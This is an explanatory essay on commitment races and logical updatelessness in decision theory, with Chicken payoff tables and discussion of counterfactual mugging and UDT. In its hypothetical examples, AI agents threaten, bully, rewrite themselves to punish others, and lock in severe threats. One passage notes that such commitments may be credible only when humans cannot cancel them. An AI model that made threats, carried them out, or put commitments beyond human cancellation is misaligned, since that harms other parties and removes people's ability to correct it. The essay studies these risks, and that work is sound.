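# Logical updatelessness as a remedy for commitment races between bounded agents

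## Commitment races and the two kinds of updating

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing to a course of action before it learns, or works out, what the others have committed to, though all of them would do better if they all waited. Much of the writing on the subject, which belongs to decision theory and game theory, concerns agents with unusually good insight into one another, such as computer programs that can read each other's code. Reasoning about an opponent can harm such an agent, because it may discover that the opponent has already committed and then have no better option than to give way.

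Logical updatelessness is one proposed remedy. A logically updateless agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet computed what the others will do, and it keeps that policy whatever it later computes, so it loses nothing by computing late. Theorists disagree about whether this would end the race or only move it to an earlier choice, and attempts to design such an agent have also run into difficulties.

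### The advantage of committing first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can benefit from limiting their own options. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to get it for $16,000. If he simply says he won't pay more, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

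But the seller can commit in the same way. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other party must then choose between a poor bargain and none. He then made the parties bargain by letter. A letter binds its writer once signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives, and may have signed one too by then. If the buyer has sworn to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred either price to no sale. Schelling added that a party may gain if everyone knows that messages can't reach it, since news of the other's commitment then can't deter it from making its own. Schelling's *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) traces the idea to graduate school, where he read reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding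 book on game theory rather than the book itself.

The term "commitment race" comes from the AI-risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), who in *The Commitment Races problem* applied the same logic to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent responds to its incentives as they stand, even if someone has rigged them by making a threat. Kokotajlo called these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them interact, whichever commits first can largely control the other. In ordinary life, concern for reputation restrains this behavior, since giving in to one bully invites the next. Kokotajlo worried about cases where the stakes are too high, or reputation too weak, for that restraint to hold, and he noted that early commitment can be advantageous even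 in repeated games where reputation matters a good deal.

"First" here refers to logical time, the order in which agents work out facts about each other's reasoning, rather than clock time. Each agent learns about the others through its own sequence of reasoning steps, and its choice at a given step adapts to the commitments it has discovered by then. Suppose one program runs on Sunday and spends the whole day simulating an opponent that will run on Monday, while the Monday program goes straight without examining anyone. The Sunday program acts earlier by the clock but later in logical time, because its choice depends on the result of the Monday program's reasoning and not vice versa. The better forecaster may end up yielding in a commitment race, even though better forecasts help in most contests.

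Hasty commitments can also conflict. Kokotajlo gave the example of two artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with broadly human or greater abilities, that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other sets its limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains that can give a different answer. When they meet years later, each judges the other's demand to be bullying. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), in which two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 percent before seeing that the other has done the same.

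Kokotajlo argued that even capable agents may fail to foresee such a disaster and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit operates before they have had time to do so. The agents collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, so they may commit while they still reason badly about these matters. He said he held these claims weakly, and they rest on an argument about incentives, not on observations of machines behaving this way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) nonetheless lists commitment races among the dangers of giving AI agents the ability to commit, which it treats as a natural answer to problems of trust between them. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot cancel it, which gives people a reason to hand more control to the machines.

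### Three policies for Chicken

The game of Chicken is the standard simple model of the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0.

Each driver does best to swerve when expecting the other to go straight, which yields 1 instead of 0, and to go straight when expecting the other to swerve, which yields 4 instead of 3. Mutual swerving is therefore unstable when the drivers can choose only single moves, even though it gives the largest total. Two drivers who race to commit, with equal chances of winning and no crashes, average 2.5 each, compared with 3 from mutual swerving, and every crash lowers that average. Waiting doesn't secure the 3 either, because drivers who neither commit nor coordinate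 have one symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes straight half the time, averages 2, and crashes in one encounter out of four. To get 3 each, they need some arrangement that makes mutual swerving stable.

When agents can examine each other, it makes sense to compare policies instead of moves. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe or compute. Three of them are enough to show most of what is at issue:

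- Press: go straight regardless.
- Yield: swerve regardless.
- Deter: swerve, but against an opponent committed to going straight, go straight with probability 0.3.

The probability of 0.3 is slightly above one quarter, the point at which pressing stops being worth more than 3. When Press meets Deter, the Press player gets 4 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, an average of 2.8. The Deter player gets 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.7. The full table follows, with the left player's payoff first.

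| | Press | Yield | Deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 2.8, 0.7 |
| **Yield** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Deter** | 0.7, 2.8 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

A pair of policies is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. Press against Yield is an equilibrium, even though the result is unfair. The Press player gets 4 and would get only 3 with either alternative. The Yield player gets 1 and would get 0.7 by switching to Deter or 0 by switching to Press.

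Deter against Deter is also an equilibrium, but only a weak one. Against a Deter opponent, Press earns 2.8, while Deter and Yield both earn 3. A player can therefore switch from Deter to Yield without losing anything, and the two policies produce identical behaviour as long as nobody presses. If a share *q* of a player's possible opponents have switched to Yield and the rest play Deter, Press earns 2.8 + 1.2*q* on average, which exceeds 3 once *q* passes one sixth.

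Agents are tempted to race when one can settle its policy before the other does. Suppose the opponent is a best-responder, an agent that works out which policy it faces and then adopts the one that does best against it. An agent that settles on Yield gets 1, because the opponent presses. Settling on Deter gets it 3, because the opponent is better off swerving. Settling on Press gets it 4, because the opponent yields. Press is therefore the best choice for an agent that can commit first and be sure the other will notice and respond. If two agents both reason this way, each assuming the other is the best-responder, both choose Press and get 0.

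### Updatelessness and the coin

Updatelessness grew out of problems in which an agent's later, better-informed self spoils a plan that its earlier self would have endorsed. The best known is counterfactual mugging, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a reliable and perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on heads. (Nesov's version reverses the sides of the coin and has a prize of $10,000.) The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

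Paying now brings you nothing. Nesov closed off the easy reasons for paying anyway. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect, and you hear of the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would have forced you to pay. Yet before the toss, being a payer was worth

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450,

while being a refuser was worth nothing. Omega does not need to be infallible for this to hold. If the predictor judges both payers and refusers correctly with probability *a*, paying has the higher expected value whenever *a* exceeds 0.55.

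The two most familiar decision theories are causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which rates it by what one should expect on learning that one had performed it. According to the reference article *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents who follow either theory refuse Omega's request when it comes, though they would see the value of agreeing if someone raised the matter beforehand. Like Schelling's house buyer, they would like to bind their future selves because someone else's conduct depends on what they would do.

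Wei Dai's updateless decision theory removes the need for an agent to bind itself. An agent's prior is the set of beliefs it uses to evaluate policies before taking the information in question into account. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best under its prior and follows it whatever it learns later. In the mugging, it pays even after seeing the coin, because a policy of paying has an expected value of $450 under its prior.

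An updateless agent still learns, though people sometimes think it refuses to. It looks at the coin, and its policy may prescribe different acts for heads and tails, but it does not choose its policy again using only the branch it has landed in. Deter, for example, depends heavily on information, because an agent cannot follow it without finding out whether the opponent has committed to going straight.

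The benefit does not depend on a being like Omega, either. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, described a card game between two ordinary players. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High, under a scoring rule that makes honesty his best strategy, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws Low, she loses nothing by showing the card, because Bob will say 0, but she loses something by hiding it. However, Bob understands Alice well. If she shows Low cards, he will assume a hidden card is High and say 1, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws High, or 50 cents on average over both cards. If she always hides her card, he can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. Before the draw, she would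 therefore choose to hide. Once she has drawn Low, she keeps to that plan only if she still gives weight to the possibility of having drawn High. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

### The same bet on a digit of pi

The coin can be replaced with a calculation. Omega will ask you for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is even, and will pay you $1,000 if it is odd, provided you would have paid had it been even. You chose the digit's position yourself before you heard the rules, so Omega did not pick it with the answer in mind. You have not computed the digit, so you think odd and even are equally likely, and the expected value of being willing to pay is again $450. You then compute the digit and find that it is even.

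Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) introduced this variant, using the 10,000th digit of pi. Many people who would pay in the coin version are reluctant to pay in this one, because they feel that a digit, unlike a coin flip, could not have turned out differently. Nesov called that intuition false and described how Omega might work out what the agent would do if the result were the opposite. Omega takes the program that constitutes the agent, replaces the part that calculates the digit with the opposite result, and runs the modified program to see whether it hands over the money.

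An empirically updateless agent doesn't update on observations, such as how a coin landed. Logical updatelessness extends this to the results of computations, such as a digit of pi or the output of another agent's program. An agent can be empirically but not logically updateless. In counterfactual mugging, such an agent pays when the coin lands heads but refuses when a digit of pi replaces the coin and comes out even.

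*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a short argument for paying on the digit as well. An AI with little computing power has to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have enough power to compute the digit easily. The AI cannot compute it, so it can only decide whether the program should pay. With Nesov's larger prize, deciding that it should amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on digits of pi at all will take that bet and write a program that pays, even though the program can see that the digit is even. If a program ought to act as its author would have wished, it should pay, and so should an agent whose author is its own earlier self. Someone who denies that a smarter successor has any obligation to do what its more ignorant predecessor would have wished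 will reject this last step, and the argument offers little to change that person's mind.

Such an agent can still benefit from calculating. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) says the agent should pay in the mugging but calculate the same digit if someone offers it a plain bet. At even odds on $100, an agent that guesses breaks even on average, while one that calculates first wins $100 every time. Judged by the prior, "calculate, then bet on the right answer" is the better policy for the plain bet, just as "pay" is the better policy for the mugging.

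Only a bounded agent, one with limited computing power, has to decide how to treat results like these. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski define logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the implications of one's own beliefs, or equivalently about computations, and note that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for it. The theory assumes logical omniscience. A standard probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, as Demski and Garrabrant observe in their survey. A logically omniscient reasoner would therefore have the parity of the trillionth digit in its prior from the start. It would always have valued the policy of paying at a loss of $100 rather than a gain of $450, and it would have no earlier state of uncertainty whose policy it could follow. It would still be uncertain about the coin, because unlimited computing power does not determine how a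 fair coin will fall.

Every real agent is bounded, but the formal theory of updatelessness was developed around ideal ones. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) pointed out that the toy models where updatelessness can be defined contain a logically omniscient agent that learns only from observations. Such an agent starts out as capable as it will ever be. A bounded agent also learns mathematics over time, so it is supposed to judge its policies using the beliefs of an earlier, less capable version of itself.

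To judge a policy in the pi version, the agent also needs some idea of what would happen if the digit were odd, when in fact it is even. A statement about what would be true if a fixed computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual. Its "if" clause is logically impossible, unlike one about a coin that might have landed the other way, and theorists have no agreed method for deciding which logical counterfactuals are true.

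### How thinking reveals a commitment

In a commitment race, an opponent's decision may be like a digit of pi, a fact that an agent can learn by computation. Suppose two programs play Chicken, and each has a complete copy of the other's code from the beginning. One program's code is ten thousand lines long, and every path through it ends in going straight. Nobody has announced this, but the other program can find out by reading the code carefully enough or by running it. It will then know that its opponent will go straight, as surely as if it had watched a driver throw the steering wheel out of the window.

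Empirical updatelessness makes no difference here because the agent has observed nothing since the game began. If the code had arrived partway through, empirical updatelessness would cover its arrival, but not the work of computing what the code does. An agent that updates on its computations concludes that the opponent goes straight, compares a payoff of 1 for swerving with 0 for going straight, and swerves. Someone who foresaw this would have had good reason to write the ten thousand lines of the opposing program.

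The agent does not have to finish the calculation. A rough simulation, or a few minutes' thought about what sort of program a clever author would enter in such a game, will shift its estimate of what the opponent will do. With these payoffs, a best-responder swerves as soon as it thinks the opponent more likely than not to go straight. If *r* is the probability that the opponent goes straight, the expected value of swerving is 3 − 2*r* and that of going straight is 4 − 4*r*, which are equal when *r* is one half. An agent that starts with an estimate of 0.4 and expects further thought to push it past 0.5 therefore has a motive to stop thinking and commit at once, which creates the race in logical time. Kokotajlo thought the pressure would be greatest when other agents can follow an agent's reasoning and act on it, since bluffing is then impossible and each further moment of reflection carries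 a risk.

A logically updateless agent would choose its policy using the estimates it held before the computation, and could then compute for as long as it liked. If it has chosen Deter and then discovers that the opponent is playing Press, it goes straight with probability 0.3 and averages 0.7, whereas swerving would have earned it 1 for certain. This expected loss of 0.3 corresponds to the $100 in the mugging. The agent accepts it because the opponent might instead work out that pressing would earn only 2.8 and swerve, which leaves both of them with 3.

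Kokotajlo saw updatelessness as a cause of commitment races rather than a cure, because going updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, and consequentialist agents have strong incentives to do it as early as they can.

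## The case that agents who do not update on computed commitments need not race

Wei Dai has left open whether updateless decision theory (UDT) can deal with commitment races. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists seven problems that were still unsolved when Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory. One is that commitment races extend into logical time, and it is "not clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work". Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

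If logical updatelessness could be made to work, there is a good argument that the race would stop:

1. An agent has a reason to race only if learning of another agent's commitment would leave it worse off.
2. An updateless agent responds to that knowledge in the way its prior would have wished.
3. So, judged by the prior, the knowledge cannot leave it worse off.
4. So it has no reason to commit before it has learned what the other agent will do.

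### When knowledge does harm

Information is usually worth having. Suppose an agent playing Chicken thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its opponent will go straight, and nothing the agent does will affect the opponent's choice. If the agent acts on this estimate, its best choice is to go straight, which has an expected payoff of 2.4. If it reads the opponent's code first, it can do the opposite of what the opponent will do, which raises its expected payoff to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8. Standard theorems in decision theory show that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent whose surroundings do not react to its having the information.

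But an opponent that foresees the reading may commit to going straight, and the agent will then swerve and get 1. That is 1.4 less than the 2.4 it expected without reading, so the agent has a motive to commit first.

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* limited its claim to agents of this kind, which choose entirely by expected consequences. In the discussion that followed, Kokotajlo agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases safely. He was less confident that the AI systems people actually build would be rational in that sense.

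### Answering a commitment as the prior would have wished

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety researcher who devised timeless decision theory, which is closely related to Dai's theory, thinks updatelessness is what prevents information from doing this harm. In his view, an updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted it to in that branch of the possibilities. The response may not be the best one for that branch considered alone, but an updateless agent doesn't choose its responses by that standard.

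Suppose an agent playing Chicken discovers that its opponent is committed to going straight. Its past self would have wanted it to go straight often enough that the opponent does better by swerving, because an opponent who expects it simply to swerve will make the commitment. Deter works this way. The same reasoning supports Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, which is to accept them just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them.

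Deter is not always the right answer, though. Some opponents go straight whatever policy they face. In the discussion of Dai's list, a commenter gave the example of a rock with "straight" written on it, and thought it obvious that any sane decision theory would swerve. Nothing deters a rock. Against one, Yield gets 1 and Deter gets 0.7. Against a best-responder, Yield gets 1 and Deter gets 3. If the prior gives probability *p* to rocks and *b* to best-responders, and the two policies do equally well against everyone else, then Deter is better when

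2*b* > 0.3*p*,

that is, when there are more than three best-responders for every twenty rocks. An agent whose prior meets this condition will sometimes crash into rocks, and will have chosen a policy that makes this possible with its eyes open.

If an agent swerves only for opponents that look like rocks, authors have a reason to write programs that look like rocks. A program written to go straight because agents swerve for rocks looks much like a rock once it is running. This policy is safe only when the agent can tell why its opponent is committed, and the opponent's code may not contain that information. Under a prior that takes this into account, the best policy may well be to treat rocks and their imitators alike and accept the occasional loss.

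### Why the information cannot hurt

The third step of the argument follows from comparing two sets of policies. Let *U*(π) be the expected payoff of policy π under the prior, including the reactions of any opponents who can predict it. Some policies ignore the result of a given computation. Others make the agent's act depend on the result. An agent that can learn the result may still choose a policy that ignores it, so every option open to the ignorant agent is open to the informed one as well:

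max *U*(π) over all policies ≥ max *U*(π) over policies that ignore the result.

At worst, an updateless agent does what it would have done in ignorance.

This suggests a way to design such agents. If a program calculates that learning a fact would lower its expected payoff, the calculation must include at least one case where the program responds badly to the fact, and the program can change that response in advance. The agent above expected 2.4 without reading its opponent's code and 1 after reading it, because it would swerve on finding a committed opponent. If it adopts Deter instead, an opponent who foresees the reading does better to swerve. The agent then gets 3, which is 0.6 more than it expected without reading the code.

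The guarantee covers only expected payoffs under the prior. An agent that plays Deter and meets a rock does worse than one that yields, and it knows this at the time. The inequality also leaves out the resources that computing uses and the possibility that opponents react to what the agent knows, regardless of how it intends to use that knowledge.

Yudkowsky made an exception for that last case. He thought a rational agent would have reason to fear information only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned something, and that the punisher ought to lose by doing so. In Chicken, whether the punisher loses depends on how its opponents respond. Suppose a driver goes straight against anyone who has read its code. If its readers then swerve, it gets 4 and gains from the punishment. If its readers play Deter, it gets 2.8 on average, when it could have had 3 by swerving. A driver willing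 to lose 0.2 can still punish them, and they will be worse off for having read the code. But it has no incentive to do so, and an agent seldom has reason to expect opponents to harm it when they would also harm themselves. It is harder to say whether opponents might have committed to such behaviour earlier, when it looked profitable.

### Not updating and not looking

Refusing to look at the opponent is different from being updateless, but it has some merits. In a game of chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold. An opponent who knows this gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the driver won't see it. Similarly, an agent that reads code can decline to simulate its opponent. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to race to commit first in order to influence the other.

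They may still crash, because each has to act on its prior alone. Without some means of coordinating, they play the symmetric equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, where each gets an average payoff of 2. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes a worse possibility. If both sides commit before looking at each other, each may lock in a severe threat. When they look, neither can withdraw its threat or give in to the other's, so both carry out their threats. The post nonetheless disputes that agents face enough time pressure to make the problem deeply unsolvable.

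A logically updateless agent can safely run its opponent's program to the end, because it will not change its policy in response to the result. Two agents that examine each other and both play Deter get 3 each, compared with an average of 2 for two drivers who don't examine each other.

An agent that declines to simulate its opponent is also making a commitment. It binds itself to act on its current beliefs, hoping the opponent will notice and adjust. It must therefore still decide how to act on the beliefs it happens to have, which is the question that declining to simulate was meant to avoid.

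### Why there would be no hurry

Some defenders of updatelessness have a shorter argument that such agents cannot race. An agent's program and prior determine its policy, so the policy is a mathematical fact from the start. By computing, the agent discovers what its decision was always going to be. Two such agents may take different amounts of time to discover this, but neither makes its decision "first".

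That is true of the decisions, but even when both choices are fixed facts, one agent can be ahead of the other in logical time, which is the kind of priority that matters in a race. The Monday program in the earlier example was always going to go straight, and the Sunday program was always going to find this out and swerve. While computing, each agent is also uncertain about both its own output and its opponent's, and it may believe that one affects the other. If it thinks an aggressive policy will make its opponent give way, it has a motive for aggression even though the answer is fixed. The better reason not to hurry is that an updateless agent would arrive at the same policy however late it learned what its opponent was doing.

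Agents may also want to be first in order to influence others. For example, an agent that settles on Press gets 4 against a best-responder. But an updateless agent can take its time and still influence others, provided they have the computing power to predict which policy it will eventually choose. A best-responder that can predict this policy will respond to it whether or not the agent has finished choosing it.

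That proviso matters when agents are bounded. An opponent that stops reading after an hour learns little about a policy that takes a day to derive, so it may press an agent whose policy, if understood, would have deterred it. *Open-minded updatelessness* attributes the strategic advantage in a commitment race to agents who are *known* to be updateless. An agent that works out its policy as it goes loses some transparency, which a commenter sympathetic to the approach admitted could be very harmful in some situations. The agent may therefore have reason to settle on a short, readable policy, even if a longer calculation would have found a better one. This pressure to finish early is weaker than the original one, because the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

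### Two agents with the same prior

The argument is at its strongest when two agents share a prior, know that they share it, and have as much computing power as they need to find the policy it favours. Suppose the prior gives an 80 percent chance that the opponent is another agent of the same kind, 10 percent that it is a best-responder and 10 percent that it is a rock. Since two agents of the same kind will reach the same answer, each can compare the results of their both adopting a given policy:

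| Policy | Same kind (80%) | Best-responder (10%) | Rock (10%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| **Yield** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.60 |
| **Deter** | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.77 |

Both choose Deter. When they meet, both swerve and get 3. Each would choose Deter even if it finished its calculation a week after the other, or knew the other's policy before working out its own.

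This argument depends more on the agents' shared prior than on their computing power. Two agents that try to predict each other by simulation can get stuck in a regress, each simulating the other simulating it, and more computing power only extends the regress. Agents that know they reason alike can skip the simulation and ask what would happen if both chose the same policy. This assumes that an agent may treat its opponent's choice as varying with its own. A causal decision theorist would hold the opponent's choice fixed, and would count the payoff of 0 when both agents press as a reason against Press only if there were independent grounds for expecting the opponent to press.

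The commenter who gave the example of the rock was developing a different approach, based on agents that haggle, which leads to a similar result. Each agent first tries for the best payoff the game could give it, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents reaches a set of payoffs that the group can guarantee. Two identical agents of this kind both swerve in a version of Chicken where mutual swerving beats tossing a coin for who goes straight. With three or more players, the haggling can end in an outcome that wastes possible gains, even if the game is symmetric and the agents are identical. The work was unpublished at the time, and the commenter withdrew some earlier claims about it during the discussion.

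Agents also need to know that they are alike. In another problem on Dai's list, most of a population follows updateless or timeless decision theory, a few members follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell who is who. The agents meet in random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The majority cooperate because their opponents probably reason as they do. The causal decision theorists defect and do better than the majority. In Chicken, Deter gives some protection against such outsiders, but only if an agent can recognise that its opponent is committed to going straight.

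### Going back in logical time

Agents that did not begin with a shared prior might still get the benefit of early commitments without making them early. A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* described updateless decision theory as a power to travel back in logical time. An agent facing blackmail, for example, asks what it would have committed to if it had thought about the situation before it arose, but with the intelligence it has now, and then does that. On this account, Kokotajlo was wrong to liken going updateless to making many hasty commitments at once, because the agent needs at most one commitment, to being updateless, and can work out what this requires as situations arise.

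The commenter compared an agent's life to a tree that branches at each observation or decision that, as far as the agent knew beforehand, could have gone differently. Ideally the agent would work out the best commitment for every branch in advance, but that would take far too much work. So it waits to see which branch it is in, and only then works out what a plan for the whole tree would have had it do there. The commenter conceded that even this is too much work in practice, so real agents rely on rules of thumb drawn from experience and lose some bargaining advantage. The commenter thought this was usually a good trade, because general capability matters more than skill in negotiation.

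Kokotajlo objected that nobody had said what the hypothetical means. An agent's current intelligence includes what it has learned, such as that situations like this one occur, and how often. To imagine itself thinking "before, but with my current intelligence", the agent has to remove some of its knowledge and keep the rest. Kokotajlo had heard of several ways to do this, and as far as he could recall, they all failed.

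If the agent keeps too much of its present knowledge, it gives in. Suppose it has learned that nine in ten of the opponents it might meet are rocks and the rest are best-responders. Yield is then worth 1 and Deter 0.93, so the imagined earlier self commits to yielding, and best-responders go on exploiting it. If the agent also keeps the knowledge that its present opponent is pressing, Yield is worth 1 and Deter only 0.7, so going back in logical time makes no difference.

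If the agent removes too much knowledge, it makes commitments that look foolish in retrospect. An imagined self that knows very little about other agents might suppose that four in five are best-responders and the rest are like itself. Press is then worth 3.2 and Deter 3, so it commits to Press. Two agents that reason this way will crash, because each obeys an earlier self that knew too little to foresee the crash. Whether the remedy produces restraint or aggression therefore depends on the prior.

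Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself to it. When readers asked what would have gone wrong, he replied that every version he knew of would have led to some disastrous behaviour, but that he wasn't sure and had no clear example in mind. His objection is strongest as a demand for a definition, because the instruction to act as one would have committed to act doesn't determine what to do until someone specifies which knowledge to remove.

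A small model shows how much that definition must specify. In the version of Chicken used in *Open-minded updatelessness*, a predictor that can fully simulate the agent's policy moves first. A Normal predictor makes the best response to what it predicts, while a Crazy one always goes straight. The agent doesn't know that Crazy predictors are possible until it sees its opponent go straight. With the payoffs used here, an agent that always goes straight gets 4 from a Normal predictor and 0 from a Crazy one. An agent that swerves when the predictor goes straight gets 1 from either, because a Normal predictor foresees the swerve and goes straight. If the probability of a Crazy predictor is *e*, always going straight is the better policy when 4(1 − *e*) > 1, or when *e* is below three quarters.

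If an agent plans always to go straight and the predictor goes straight anyway, the agent can infer that the predictor is Crazy. If it keeps that inference, it swerves, and a Normal predictor that foresees this will also go straight. To go back in logical time, the agent must remove the inference but keep its new understanding that Crazy predictors exist, and then judge its policies by the value of *e* it would have held beforehand. But it never held a value for *e*, because it hadn't thought of Crazy predictors.

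## The case that the race moves to the choice of prior

The argument that updateless agents need not race has a similar gap. It shows that knowledge cannot leave an agent worse off by the standard of its prior, but takes the prior for granted. A bounded agent's prior is whatever it believed when it stopped revising the beliefs it uses to judge policies. If it had stopped earlier or later, it might have chosen a different policy. Critics of the remedy therefore expect agents to race over when to stop.

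### What going updateless settles

Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Suppose, for example, that an agent playing Chicken might learn the answers to three yes-or-no questions before it acts: whether the opponent's program always goes straight, whether it simulates other programs, and whether its author expected to meet an agent like this one. A policy specifies whether to swerve or go straight for each of the eight possible sets of answers, so adopting one commits the agent to eight responses at once. With ten questions, it would commit the agent to 1,024.

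An agent that commits only to being updateless can work out its responses as it needs them, but its prior has already fixed them, so it has bound itself to responses it doesn't yet know. Whether that was wise depends on what it believed when it committed. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent without logical omniscience must decide how long to think about game theory, and about what various programs will output, before it commits. He later said he wrote the post after talking to Abram Demski and realising that agents have to build up their hypotheses and priors gradually. Even an agent that never updates on an observation may therefore rush its own reasoning.

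Demski supports much of updateless decision theory but considers its need for a prior a real drawback. In *coherent care*, he explains that for each problem in a wide class of decision problems, some updateless procedure does best, but no single procedure does best on all of them. The problem doesn't specify a prior, so the procedure must include one. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this drawback because they need only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. According to Demski, one of the main open questions for supporters of updateless decision theory is what a prior is in real life and which mathematical truths it should already contain. In a commitment race, the mathematical truths in question include what the opponent's program will do.

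### Using information without being steered by it

An agent that lets its action depend on some fact can fit the action to its circumstances, but it also gives some control over the action to anyone who can influence the fact. If it swerves whenever it finds its opponent committed, it avoids a crash, but the opponent can make it swerve by committing. Ignoring the commitment removes that control but risks a crash. For each fact in each situation, the agent has to weigh the gain from using the fact against the independence it gives up.

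An agent can use a fact in some situations and ignore it in others. If it knew that the digit of pi would be useful only in a quiz, it could plan to compute the digit for the quiz and act as if it were ignorant everywhere else. If it instead knew that ignorance would help only when Omega called, it could plan to ignore the digit then and use it the rest of the time. An agent with a complete list of the situations ahead of it would not face the trade-off. Real agents don't know which situations they will meet or which facts will matter in them, and there are facts they have never thought of, so most of their choices about what to use are guesses based on the prior.

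In a commitment race, it is harder than it sounds for an agent to learn everything first and decide afterwards what to use. By contrast, standard economic analyses suggest that a person can ignore information without any loss, according to Wang, an economist at Duke University.

Suppose an agent has run its opponent's program and found that it plays Press. A second procedure inside the agent decides whether to use this finding. If the procedure takes the finding into account, it calculates that swerving is now the best response and lets the agent use the finding. The agent then swerves, so an opponent that foresaw this was right to press. If the procedure ignores the finding, its answer was settled beforehand, and the agent is following an updateless policy chosen using an earlier prior. Adding a third procedure to supervise the second raises the same question about the third.

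An agent also can't avoid this problem by having an isolated copy of itself study the opponent and report only what is safe to know. The report depends on what the copy finds, so an opponent that can predict the copy can influence the report. Even silence is informative if the copy stays silent whenever it finds a commitment. The rules for reporting would have to be fixed before the copy started work, using the agent's beliefs at that time.

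### Two reasonable agents that crash

Imagine an agent that has thought only briefly about whom it might meet in Chicken. It believes that a share *y* of opponents play Yield and that the rest play Press, and it is choosing between Press, Yield and Deter. Their expected payoffs are:

- Press: 4*y*
- Yield: 3*y* + (1 − *y*) = 1 + 2*y*
- Deter: 3*y* + 0.7(1 − *y*) = 0.7 + 2.3*y*

| Share expected to yield | Press | Yield | Deter |
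|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| 0.8 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 2.54 |

Press beats Yield when 4*y* > 1 + 2*y*, or *y* > 0.5. Deter never does best, because its advantage comes from changing the behaviour of opponents who respond to it, and this prior contains none.

An updateless agent with *y* = 0.6 therefore chooses Press. If it meets another agent with the same prior, both go straight and both get 0. Each may have read the other's program beforehand and known that the other would go straight, but Press means going straight regardless. If only one had updated on what it read, it would have swerved and got 1, and the other would have got 4.

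Neither agent reasoned badly by the standard of its own prior, since 2.4 is more than 2.2. The prior may even be accurate. Suppose that 60 percent of a population yields, the other 40 percent consists of agents like these two, and they all meet at random. Agents in the 40 percent find that six in ten opponents yield, and they average 2.4, while the yielders average 2.2. In this population, 16 percent of encounters are crashes.

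The two agents overlook the possibility that some of the opponents they expect to press may be reasoning as they are. Suppose each gave a probability *s* to meeting an agent bound to reach the same decision as itself, and applied its original prior to everyone else. Press would then be worth 2.4(1 − *s*), and Yield would be worth 2.2(1 − *s*) + 3*s*. Yield is better once *s* exceeds one sixteenth, so even a small probability of meeting such an agent would prevent the crash. However, two agents can press for different reasons. If one has *y* = 0.6 and the other has *y* = 0.8, both choose Press, but neither has much reason to think the other is a copy of itself. How often capable agents would share a prior is a separate and disputed question.

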